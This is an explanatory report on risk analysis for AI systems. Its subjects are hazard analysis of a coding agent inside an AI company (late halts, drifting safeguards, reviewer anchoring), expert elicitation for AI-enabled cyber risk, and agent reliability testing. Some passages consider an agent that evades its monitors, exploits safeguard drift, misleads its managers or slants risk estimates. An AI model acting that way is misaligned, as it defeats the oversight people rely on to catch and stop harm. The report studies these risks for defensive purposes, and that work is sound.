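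### Powers without a named owner

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks the plan for a system before anyone builds it. Its usual input is a "concept of operations", a document describing who controls what, by which commands, and with what feedback. AI developers don't publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and legal duties. Where these sources did not show who governs something, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. They then compared the requirements that followed from this document with research, whistleblowers' accounts and press investigations, and marked each requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

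The analysis found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in a model with 21 control relationships. The public record is fairly detailed on monitoring, access controls and code review, but much less detailed on who is in charge of them. Four tasks have no named owner: keeping the agent's access policy up to date, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires the risk assessments, as well as incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Outsiders might therefore expect to be able to check who is responsible for both.

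Policies have a similar problem. The company has a list of commands the agent may run and a sandbox that limits what the agent can access, but the documents don't identify who writes the rules for either. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they could approve a hundred reasonable exceptions without noticing how loose the rules had become.

Carlucci and colleagues also find that a named executive can expand deployment, by authorising temporary use of a model before its audit is complete, while nobody has a matching power to reduce it. Their own table, however, gives the same executive the power to restrict deployment as part of decisions about scaling, so the gap is narrower than it sounds. Nobody is named as having the power to pull back a model that is already in use, which the company would need in an emergency.

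These are gaps in public documents. The companies may well have staff who do all of this, but an outsider can't tell which companies do. The benefits agency could run a small version of the check on its own manual. For each power, such as halting the agent or changing the rule for referring claims, it would write down who holds it, what information reaches them, and who takes over when they are on holiday.

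### A halt command that comes too late

Analysts using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) take the control structure as given and look for commands that are missing, wrong or badly timed. They begin with losses, the outcomes that an organisation cannot accept. Carlucci and colleagues list six losses and concentrate on two, the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. They work back from these to eight hazards. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In one of the eight, the safeguards don't match the capabilities of the model in use, and in another, the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. Analysts can invert a hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "oversight must be faster than the agent for any action that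 affects safety".

The next step is a diagram of who controls what. The safety and security team can halt the agent or replace its output. A software engineer can also halt the agent, instruct it and change its permissions. The agent controls the codebase by writing code and running commands. Feedback travels back up the same lines. Each controller acts on a mental or computational picture of what it controls (its "process model"), and many accidents begin when this picture is wrong or out of date.

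Analysts then take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. For the safety team's halt command, the answers are:

- nobody gives it although the agent is producing harmful output
- somebody gives it while the agent is working normally
- somebody gives it after the harmful output has already appeared.

STPA also has a prompt for commands that stop too soon or last too long. Carlucci and colleagues leave it blank for this command, although a long halt would be harmful at the benefits agency.

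Finally, the analysts look for causes. Carlucci and colleagues connect the late halt to four kinds of scenario, none of which requires anything to have broken. The team may know it should act but have to wait for a decision procedure. The warning may sit in a queue, or it may be buried among routine alerts. Or automated tools may pick up the harmful code and pass it on before the halt arrives.

The best way to shorten a slow response depends on what delays it. Suppose an agent's session runs from 9:00 to 12:00 and the agent makes a harmful change at 9:30. The monitor reads sessions after they end, and a person sees the flagged case at 12:30. Staff take another half hour to find out who may stop a high-priority project, and at 13:00 somebody stops the agent within seconds. The response takes three and a half hours, including three hours for detection. A faster stop button would save almost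 no time, and halving the decision time would save 15 minutes. If the monitor read the session as it happened and a person saw the flagged case 30 minutes after the harmful change, the company would save two and a half hours.

Even an hour is too long if the change goes live at 9:40. Under one of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints, if the agent outpaces its overseers, the company must slow it down or hold its output until they catch up. A hold makes a slow response less dangerous, and the two-day wait for refusal letters would do the same for the agency.

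*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) studies a similar company and also finds the late shutdown, but attributes it to a different cause. The security staff detect an attempt to send out confidential code, but they keep the agent running under closer monitoring because the research is urgent and they lack the authority to overrule the research managers, so faster monitoring would not help this company.

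### Safeguards that drift

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, is used to study how ordinary variation in work can combine into harm. Developers write vague instructions when they are in a hurry, reviewers have busy weeks, and alerts arrive late, all within normal limits. Together, these variations could slowly get a company into trouble even if it fixed every late command.

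FRAM analysts divide the work into functions and describe each by up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it consumes, whatever regulates it, and its time limits. When one function's output is an aspect of another, variation can pass from the first to the second. Carlucci and colleagues use six functions. Four are daily work: developing software with the agent, generating code, integrating changes into the codebase, and monitoring. The other two, providing infrastructure and setting policy, are background functions.

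The resulting map shows two obvious weak points. Policy regulates all four kinds of daily work, so a change in policy can weaken all of them at once. The decision to accept a change is supposed to draw on the monitor's risk score, but that score may arrive after the change has been made.

They derive four patterns from the map. One, which they call correlated control drift, happens over weeks or months. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and never withdraw them, and they delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The number of changes grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each decision is sensible on its own, but all respond to the same pressures (productivity, tiredness with false alarms, growing trust) and all reduce the margin of safety.

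Deleting rules that have caught nothing recently is a good example. A rule against something that happens once in ten years has about a 90% chance of catching nothing in any given year, and in those years it looks the same as a useless rule.

Drift is a form of dependent failure that develops over time, and its effects multiply. If the agency's miss rate drifts from 20% to 30% and its chance of a late response from 25% to 40%, someone watching only one of these rates would not be alarmed, but the serious harms in its event tree would rise from five a year to $100 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 = 12$.

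A model upgrade can open the same gap immediately, because the monitors were set up for the old model's behaviour and the new model may be more capable or just different. Suppose the agency refers every decision with a confidence score below 90%, and the supplier installs a model that gives higher scores for the same claims. The escalation rate might fall from 10% to 4% without anyone deciding to lower it.

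The third pattern, codebase saturation, is a feedback loop in which the agent writes code, tests and documentation, then reads them later as background for new tasks. After some months, people and tools are judging its work partly against standards it wrote. If the agent has a systematic blind spot, its tests probably have it too. The agency would have the same problem if it measured the agent's accuracy against last year's decisions, most of which the agent made.

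In the last pattern, the reviewer receives the agent's code together with the agent's explanation of it. The reviewer then tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended, and is less likely to ask whether it should. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this would happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. If they are right, hiring more reviewers would help with drift but do little about this anchoring. To reduce anchoring, the company would have to change what reviewers see and in what order. Experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

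### How far to trust the findings

Carlucci and colleagues derived these four patterns from public documents alone. FRAM analysts are supposed to watch people work, because what people do often differs from written procedures. The patterns are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that they occur at an AI company, or how severe they are.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts could reasonably draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another instance to sort them into general types, and they warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. To their credit, they report two FRAM patterns they dropped, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software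 quality management.

It is still unclear whether STPA finds more than older methods. The best evidence in its favour comes from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which about 20 specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration and other aviation bodies applied STPA to real systems that had already passed standard safety assessments. The organisers then compared the results with problems that had emerged in service, which neither the specialists nor the original teams had known about. The specialists found real flaws that the original teams had missed. However, the conclusions come from participants' own surveys and evaluations, the work was limited in scope, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

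A comparison led by Sulaman, a computer scientist at Lund University, found that STPA gave similar results to failure mode and effect analysis, an older method that examines components one at a time, when both were applied to the same forward collision avoidance system. That is a small technical system, though, and STPA should have its greatest advantage where people and procedures matter. Mylius does not claim that other systematic methods could not have found the causes in the AI company.

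The results of STPA also depend on the team's skill. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes the audit of a government-funded project whose talented and experienced team had applied STPA for several years without producing the expected results. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team typically needs an experienced facilitator, but a benefits agency is unlikely to have one.

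FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an AI agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to avoid its monitors. STPA can include such an agent, and some of Carlucci and colleagues' STPA scenarios involve false feedback or evasive action. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this possibility sets AI apart from earlier technologies. A capable AI agent could in principle act on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it, for example by lobbying its regulator or misleading its managers, which a chemical plant can't do. The four patterns are better read as a minimum for such an agent, because it could exploit the drift deliberately as well as benefit from it by accident.

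Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their findings by likelihood or severity. They think public information is not enough for such estimates, and that because no catastrophe has happened yet, there is no data for calculating a rate. Some risk modellers dispute this. Without a ranking, the findings are a long list of things to check with no advice on where to start. A company with incident records could rank them itself.

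### The bank that changed its risk model

Evidence that organisations drift like this comes mostly from disasters in other industries. Kroll and colleagues group the lessons under six headings: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rushing, the suppression of bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and pushing responsibility down to operators.

Kroll and colleagues' example of suppressed bad news is also a warning about risk models. The risk department of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, ran a stress test with its own model and found that the bank's bond portfolio was vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing the model's core assumptions about how deposit income would react to interest rates. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their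 money, and the bank collapsed. Kroll and colleagues attribute this to incentives for short-term profit and a culture that rejected information threatening growth.

An agency could make the same mistake without dishonesty. Suppose it plants some difficult errors among the claims and its reviewers miss 60% of them. A manager objects that real errors are never that subtle, the test team substitutes easier ones, and the miss rate returns to 20%. The manager might be right, but the agency should still keep the old errors in the test alongside the new ones, and record who changed the assumption and why. Kroll and colleagues call this traceability, and note that documents help only if people use them to make decisions.

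The Challenger disaster of 1986 is closer to the drift pattern. NASA and its contractors had come to treat a degraded state of the space shuttle as normal because it had caused no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Some engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold but had no power to stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to object is not enough, and that an organisation has to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive.

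They find a partial model in the "error budgets" that large technology companies use to keep their websites running. Managers decide in advance how much failure they will accept, and if a service exceeds the limit, the company delays new features. Executives can override the delay but must justify doing so afterwards. A similar rule for the AI company would shorten the half hour of phone calls in the late-halt example, and would help Mylius's security staff even more. Error budgets work for websites partly because downtime costs the company money. When the harm falls on benefit claimants, the agency has less reason to keep to its error budget, and a regulator may have to set it.

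These cases show that the patterns can lead to disaster, but not how often they do. Many organisations rush their work or discourage bad news for years without an accident, and nobody writes case studies about them. To estimate a rate, a modeller would need measurements from ordinary weeks as well as the week of the accident.

### From findings to numbers

Carlucci and colleagues recommend measuring the share of the agent's activity that the monitor covers, the time from alert to intervention, the volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so they propose publishing totals and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

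The figures that companies already publish don't give a miss rate. Coverage of 99.9% means that the monitor reads nearly everything, but it could still misjudge much of what it reads. The remaining 0.1% is concentrated in unusual and local set-ups, so it is not a random sample. A thousand escalations in five months is six to seven a day, which indicates the workload but not the miss rate, because nobody knows how many harmful actions went unnoticed. A company has to plant errors to estimate that rate.

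The table matches the main findings with measurements that could be used to include them in a risk model. It adds planted errors and before-and-after comparisons to Carlucci and colleagues' list.

| Finding | What to measure | What the model gains |
|---|---|---|
| Halt comes too late | Times from harmful action to alert, alert to decision, and decision to stop | The chance that the response is late |
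| Safeguards drift together | Planted errors caught by each safeguard every month; number and age of exceptions | The trend in each miss rate, and whether they rise together |
| Mismatch after an upgrade | Escalation rate and planted errors caught, just before and just after | The jump in the miss rate |
| The agent's work becomes the standard | Errors found by tests that people wrote independently but missed by the agent's own tests | The share of errors that the agent's tests can't reveal |
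| Explanations anchor reviewers | Miss rates for the same errors with and without the explanation | How far reviewers' misses depend on what the agent tells them |

The agency needs the full distribution of response times, not just the average, so that it can compare them with the time before a claimant's rent is due. If the response team stops nine failures in an hour each and takes three days over the tenth, the average is about eight hours, which is far from any of the actual times. The agency also needs to test the safeguards in the same weeks, because it could not tell from separate annual figures that reviewers and the response team were both at their worst in December.

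Most of STECA's findings need a different kind of check. For example, an auditor can ask whether anyone has the power to withdraw a model, and a drill can measure how long it takes to reach that person at three in the morning.

People also change their behaviour when someone measures it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the psychologist Cristina Banks pointed out that rewarding workers for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. If an agency gave bonuses for a low number of reported errors, that number might fall while its reviewers caught fewer mistakes than before. Planted errors are harder to manipulate in this way, provided the people who plant them don't answer to the managers whose bonuses depend on the result.

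## Expert estimates where data are missing

When data are missing, risk modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. The nuclear industry has long relied on it. An agency that already uses an AI agent can plant errors and count how many its reviewers miss, but it can't do this while it is still deciding whether to buy one. Data are also missing for disasters that have not yet happened.

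Many elicitations follow the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn what the others answered, and answer again. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri (2026) used it to ask 272 experts how AI risks compare in severity, who is most vulnerable to them, and who should deal with them. A ranking helps a government decide what to work on first, but it doesn't provide the probabilities an event tree needs for every branch. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published a method for getting those probabilities.

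### Six steps to an estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed it by modelling cyberattacks that people carry out with language models, but much of it would also work for the benefits agency.

They begin by choosing scenarios that each combine a type of attacker, target and attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, from which they keep the plausible ones where they expect AI to make a difference. Most of these have a historical precedent. They acknowledge that this selection favours familiar attacks over new ones.

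Next, they split each scenario into four parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year. They also split the probability of success into the steps of an attack. Experts can answer these narrower questions more easily, and their answers show which step stops most attackers. But a fixed list of steps omits routes that an expert would have allowed for when answering a broader question, and two experts may imagine different routes through the same step.

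The third step uses historical rates and case studies to estimate the risk without AI. For the benefits agency, this would be the harm that caseworkers' mistakes cause today. A specialist then reviews the figures. To test this review, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities. They had falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the reviewer knew that some values might be false, and the changes were large (20 to 65 percentage points). A harder test would use smaller changes and also count objections to the genuine values.

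In the fourth step, they choose indicators of what an AI model can do. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because other evidence is scarce or expensive. The two benchmarks are Cybench, with 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures how well a model can deceive people, although some of the scenarios depend on deception.

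Experts then estimate how AI changes each parameter. For a given benchmark task, they imagine an AI model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and estimate the parameter for attackers who have that model. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links benchmark scores to risk, so a new model's score can be converted into an estimate without consulting the experts again. Finally, a computer combines all the estimates.

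### The IDEA protocol

For the fifth step, SaferAI uses a version of Delphi called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first study the material, then each makes an estimate alone and gives written reasons. They then meet to discuss their largest disagreements, and people with a strong forecasting record question their reasoning. Afterwards each expert makes a second, private estimate. The experts don't have to agree, and the organisers combine the second estimates without changing them.

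Each estimate consists of four answers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the two extremes. The first three form a three-point estimate. Asking for the extremes first is meant to reduce overconfidence, because an expert who starts with a best guess tends to stay too close to it.

Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. One of SaferAI's scenarios has ten parameters and five capability levels, so each expert makes 50 estimates per round, or 200 numbers. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project on the forum LessWrong, that scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

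### From three numbers to a distribution

Suppose the benefits agency asks two experts to estimate how often its reviewers will miss a harmful error, and how often the response to a missed error will come too late. Each expert gives a range for each rate and is 90% confident that the true rate falls within it. All the figures are invented.

| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Fitted distribution | Average |
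|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: missed at review | 10% | 20% | 40% | Beta(5, 17) | 23% |
| First expert: response too late | 10% | 25% | 50% | Beta(4, 10) | 29% |
| Second expert: missed at review | 40% | 60% | 80% | Beta(10, 7) | 59% |
| Second expert: response too late | 30% | 50% | 70% | Beta(8, 8) | 50% |

A Beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, so it never produces an impossible probability. Two numbers, $a$ and $b$, set its shape:

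$$f(p) \propto p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}, \qquad \text{peak} = \frac{a-1}{a+b-2}, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Beta(5, 17) peaks at 4/20, which is the first expert's best guess of 20%. About 91% of its probability lies between 10% and 40%, close to the 90% the expert gave. The average is higher than the best guess because the range extends further above that guess than below it.

For each draw, a Monte Carlo simulation picks one of the experts at random, samples a miss rate and a late-response rate from that expert's two curves, and multiplies them by the 100 harmful errors the agent makes in a year. One draw might use the first expert with rates of 17% and 31%, giving 5.3 serious harms. The next might use the second expert with rates of 64% and 46%, giving 29.4. Over many thousands of draws, the average is about 18 serious harms a year, and about 42% of the draws exceed 20.

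Both rates in a draw come from the same expert because experts who are pessimistic about one thing are often pessimistic about another. If the computer chose an expert separately for each rate, the average would fall to 16.

However, neither expert believes the figure is near 18. The first expert's draws average 6.5 and the second's average 29. The agency would learn more by asking why they disagree than by using the combined average. Perhaps the first expert was thinking of ordinary errors and the second of hard ones. A discussion between the two rounds should reveal whether this is so.

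The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty about the underlying rates but not random variation from year to year. It also represents rare catastrophes poorly, because people find it hard to account for them when estimating an average. Murray and colleagues expect their method to understate the total where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and advise modelling those events separately.

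### Nine experts on one ransomware scenario

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the best-resourced state agencies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks a small company for ransom. Language models produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

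The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI model became more capable. Some of this may be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

The study also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people should if they take their colleagues' views as evidence. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the average ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some adjusted their confidence sensibly and others hardly at all. This tests consistency, not accuracy, since an expert far from the average may still be right.

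Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure only a third as large as the no-AI estimate, which the expert seems to have overlooked. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI, and much higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every benchmark task. No single parameter accounted for the increase across scenarios. The "current" results are for the October 2025 models, which are now more than a year old. They are also based on the assumptions that defenders don't adapt and that attackers have full access to the AI model's capabilities.

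In the other two scenarios, AI seemed to *reduce* the damage. The language models reasoned that unreliable AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. But the fall was partly an artefact of the ranges they gave. For quantities, the study uses a relative of the Beta distribution called PERT, whose average depends on the lower limit $a$, the best guess $m$ and the upper limit $b$:

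$$\text{average} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If the estimated damage from an attack without AI ranges from $1 million to $20 million, with a best guess of $3 million, the average is $5.5 million. If a language model keeps the best guess but narrows the range to between $2 million and $4 million, the average falls to $3 million, although nothing about the attack has changed. Murray and colleagues describe this effect and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

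### Language models in place of experts

Few people understand both AI and cybersecurity, and making dozens of estimates for each of nine scenarios would take them years. The cyber study therefore gave an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five imaginary specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. The study used only one round of answers because a second round did not improve them.

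On the ransomware scenario, where human answers were available, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The method multiplies quantities, so these gaps compound. If three quantities are each half the human figure, the estimated damage is an eighth of the human estimate. In the study, people's estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the language model's.

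The five specialists simulated by the language model also agreed with each other more than the nine people did, perhaps only because one model playing five parts gives less varied answers than five real specialists would. The language model sometimes estimated less danger from a more capable AI model, even though its instructions stated that this model could do everything the weaker one could.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports better results from panels of language models. Their estimates correlated at 0.87 to 0.95 with known results on three cybersecurity benchmarks, and improved when the panels received more evidence. A high correlation doesn't show that estimates are close to the true values, since an estimator that always gave a tenth of the true value would have a correlation of 1. Benchmark results are also easier to check than real-world damage, for which there were no known values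 to compare against.

Experts at the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues were interested in asking language models for estimates because human specialists are scarce. But they worried that asking a language model how dangerous language models are is somewhat circular, and that a capable model might recognise the purpose of the question and slant its answer. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even if it is no more accurate. Another option is to ask people who are good at forecasting in general, but the workshop did not settle whether they can judge a technical question about one step of an attack.

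For now, language models seem most useful for a first round of estimates. The agency could use these to find which parameters affect the result most, then spend its limited budget for human experts on those.

### One broad question or many narrow ones

Researchers can also ask for estimates of the outcome itself instead of the parameters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about epidemics. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities.

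In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader argues that SaferAI should also ask experts to estimate total damage. More attackers appear when attacks are profitable, defenders spend more when losses mount, and governments may step in. An expert estimating the total can account for these responses, but a product of fixed parameters leaves them out. The reader adds that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they disagree about the structure of the model, which the organisers chose.

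SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that a textbook on elicitation cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s that support splitting questions up. With a broad question, two experts may give different answers because they picture different events. SaferAI concedes that it doesn't know whether the improvement in the separate estimates remains once they are multiplied together, and would like to compare both methods.

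Which is better depends partly on the decision. A single total can't help the agency choose between more reviewers and a faster response team, but it would be a quick check on the calculation. If the first expert's parameters imply 6.5 harms a year and the same expert, asked directly, says 40, the event tree is probably missing something the expert knows about.

### Checking the estimates

The reader's objection about profit and attackers is an example of parameters that move together. SaferAI's ransomware scenario has ten parameters, so 45 pairs might move together. SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, but its current models leave out most of these links. Adding a link would require estimating its strength, and Jackson and colleagues warn that poor estimates could add more uncertainty than they remove.

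The usual way to test a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with flood records. There are no such records for catastrophes caused by AI, and near-misses are poorly documented. The workshop's participants found that even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources differ widely on the damage and reports seldom establish what AI contributed. As more attackers and defenders use AI routinely, it will also get harder to know what the damage would have been without it. SaferAI has not yet compared its cyber estimates with incident data.

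Participants in the workshop suggested some partial checks. Modellers can vary each input and see whether the conclusion changes. They can also build several models with different structures, as weather forecasters do. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but still rank one safeguard above another, which is often all a manager needs. These checks would not reveal a mistake that all the models share. Murray and colleagues propose the stronger check of publishing predictions before an experiment that compares people working with and without AI, then seeing whether the predictions come true.

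The benefits agency can check its experts' estimates more easily than a modeller of catastrophes can. One expert expects about 6 serious harms a year and the other about 29. If the agency follows up a random sample of refusals, it could find out within a year or so which expert was closer. This is a reason to record the estimates and the experts' reasoning before the agent goes live.

### Whether anyone can quantify loss of control

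Nobody can wait for that kind of evidence about loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues, who analysed the coding agent inside an AI company, rejected quantitative modelling of this risk for three reasons. First, there is no agreed way to divide loss of control into steps, whereas cyber modellers can start from a standard catalogue of the stages of an attack. Second, no loss-of-control catastrophe has yet occurred. Third, tests of propensity, meaning an AI model's tendency to do something harmful rather than its ability to do so, are too immature to provide a probability.

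Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation. They argue that each involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But they say the method needs more testing outside cyber risk, and that loss of control has no "without AI" estimate to start from.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI co-wrote both the cyber study and the paper by Carlucci and colleagues. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* includes a plan to apply the method to loss of control later, but in a reply in the comments, SaferAI describes its work on that risk as a different and "more qualitative" approach.

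SaferAI's argument shows that somebody could write down a sequence of steps for the coding agent and ask experts for a probability at each one. The lack of past catastrophes doesn't rule this out, since Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count either. But the cyber study can't show that the experts' estimates would be accurate, because nobody has yet checked the study's own estimates against events.

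The three objections show that the inputs are missing today, but not that they always will be. The absence of catastrophes so far is very weak evidence about the risk. If five companies had each used such agents for two years without a catastrophe, and the risk were the same in every company and year, that record would rule out only a yearly risk above about 26% per company (at 95% confidence). A newer and more capable agent might also have a different risk.

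Propensity is the hardest of the three missing measures to replace with expert judgement, because experts have so little to base it on. Much of the rest can be measured. Suppose the company's monitor misses 20% of harmful changes by the agent, and the response is too late for 25% of those it misses. Then 5% of harmful changes lead to serious harm. If the agent attempts anywhere from one harmful change in ten years to one a month, the expected number of serious harms is between 0.005 and 0.6 a year. That range is too wide for the company to claim that its agent is safe, but it can still conclude that halving the miss rate would halve the expected number of serious harms, whatever the agent's propensity.

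This holds only if the 20% applies to the changes the agent would make. An agent trying to avoid its monitor would favour the changes the monitor is worst at catching, so the company would have to measure the miss rate against a tester who tries to do the same.

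## Tests of how reliably AI systems work

The benefits agency's event tree starts from an invented rate of one harmful error per 1,000 decisions. The agency could measure the real rate by testing the agent on several thousand claims, but the result would hold only for the conditions of the test. Reliability is the probability that a system does what the job requires, for a stated time or number of tasks, under stated conditions.

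Benchmarks usually report average accuracy from one run of each task. An agency that uses an AI agent to process claims with 99% accuracy also needs to know whether the agent fails on the same claims every time or on different ones, and whether its errors misspell names or leave families without money.

### The same task five times

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks, such as searching the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers ran every task five times, and also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, simulated faults in the agent's tools, and changed data formats.

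Their measure of consistency uses $\hat{p}_t$, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task $t$, and averages over all $T$ tasks:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1 for consistency, and a task that it passes half the time scores 0. Suppose a steady agent solves the same 80% of tasks on every run, while an erratic agent solves each task on four runs out of five. Both have an average accuracy of 80%, but the steady agent's consistency is 1 and the erratic agent's is 0.36. The steady agent solves 80% of the tasks on all five runs, and the erratic agent solves none of them on all five.

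The agency could use the steady agent if it learned which kinds of claim to send to staff instead. No such rule would work for the erratic agent, but the agency could run it five times on each claim and take the majority answer. Repeated runs wouldn't help the steady agent, because it would give the same answer every time on the claims it gets wrong.

Consistency was low for every model Rabanser and colleagues tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available.

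IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a more recent figure, published by OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark built on real spreadsheets and reports, correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy would also be 62.5% if it is perfectly consistent, but about 91% if the questions are all equally hard and the attempts are independent, since $0.91^5 \approx 0.62$. In the second case, a buyer who saw only the average might not guess that Astra got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once in five attempts.

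Rewording the instructions affected some of the models Rabanser and colleagues tested much more than others. That would matter at the agency, where one claimant writes "they cut my hours" and another writes "I'm on short time". Most models coped well with tool faults, reordered fields and new date formats. This is only mildly reassuring about the payroll company's new layout, because those changes kept the meaning of the data intact, whereas the new layout leads the agent to count the same wages twice.

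A test can also contain errors. Earlier researchers found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. All the models were more accurate on those 26. An agency that tests its agent against last year's decisions will have the same problem wherever a caseworker was wrong.

### Confidence and severity

The agency's referral rule depends on the agent's confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues test the calibration of these scores by checking whether claims with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time, and their discrimination by checking whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

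An agent that reports 95% confidence on every claim and gets 95% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which claims to refer to a reviewer. That requires discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination matters more to the agency than calibration, because a confident wrong refusal never reaches a reviewer.

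To measure severity, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check each τ-bench conversation for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission. They weighted a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1, then calculated:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

The newest models broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind for every model, which is a concern for using AI agents to pay benefits.

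Rabanser and colleagues attribute this formula to Kaplan and Garrick, but Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence. The formula gives a score of 0.99 both to an agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of conversations and to one that commits high-severity violations in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues do keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that a good average can't hide rare disasters, and they also count violations at each severity level. The agency should use those separate counts in its event tree.

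### Long tasks

Errors accumulate when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one failed step ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To finish 99% of such tasks, the agent would need a reliability of about 99.99% per step, or one failure in 10,000.

This estimate is too pessimistic for an agent that notices its own mistakes. If it repairs half of them, it finishes about 61% of the tasks. The result also changes if failures cluster. Suppose nine claims in ten never cause a failed step, and each step in the remaining claims has a 10% chance of failing. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but about 90% of the claims go through without a failure. The agency can test whole claims instead of guessing how failures cluster.

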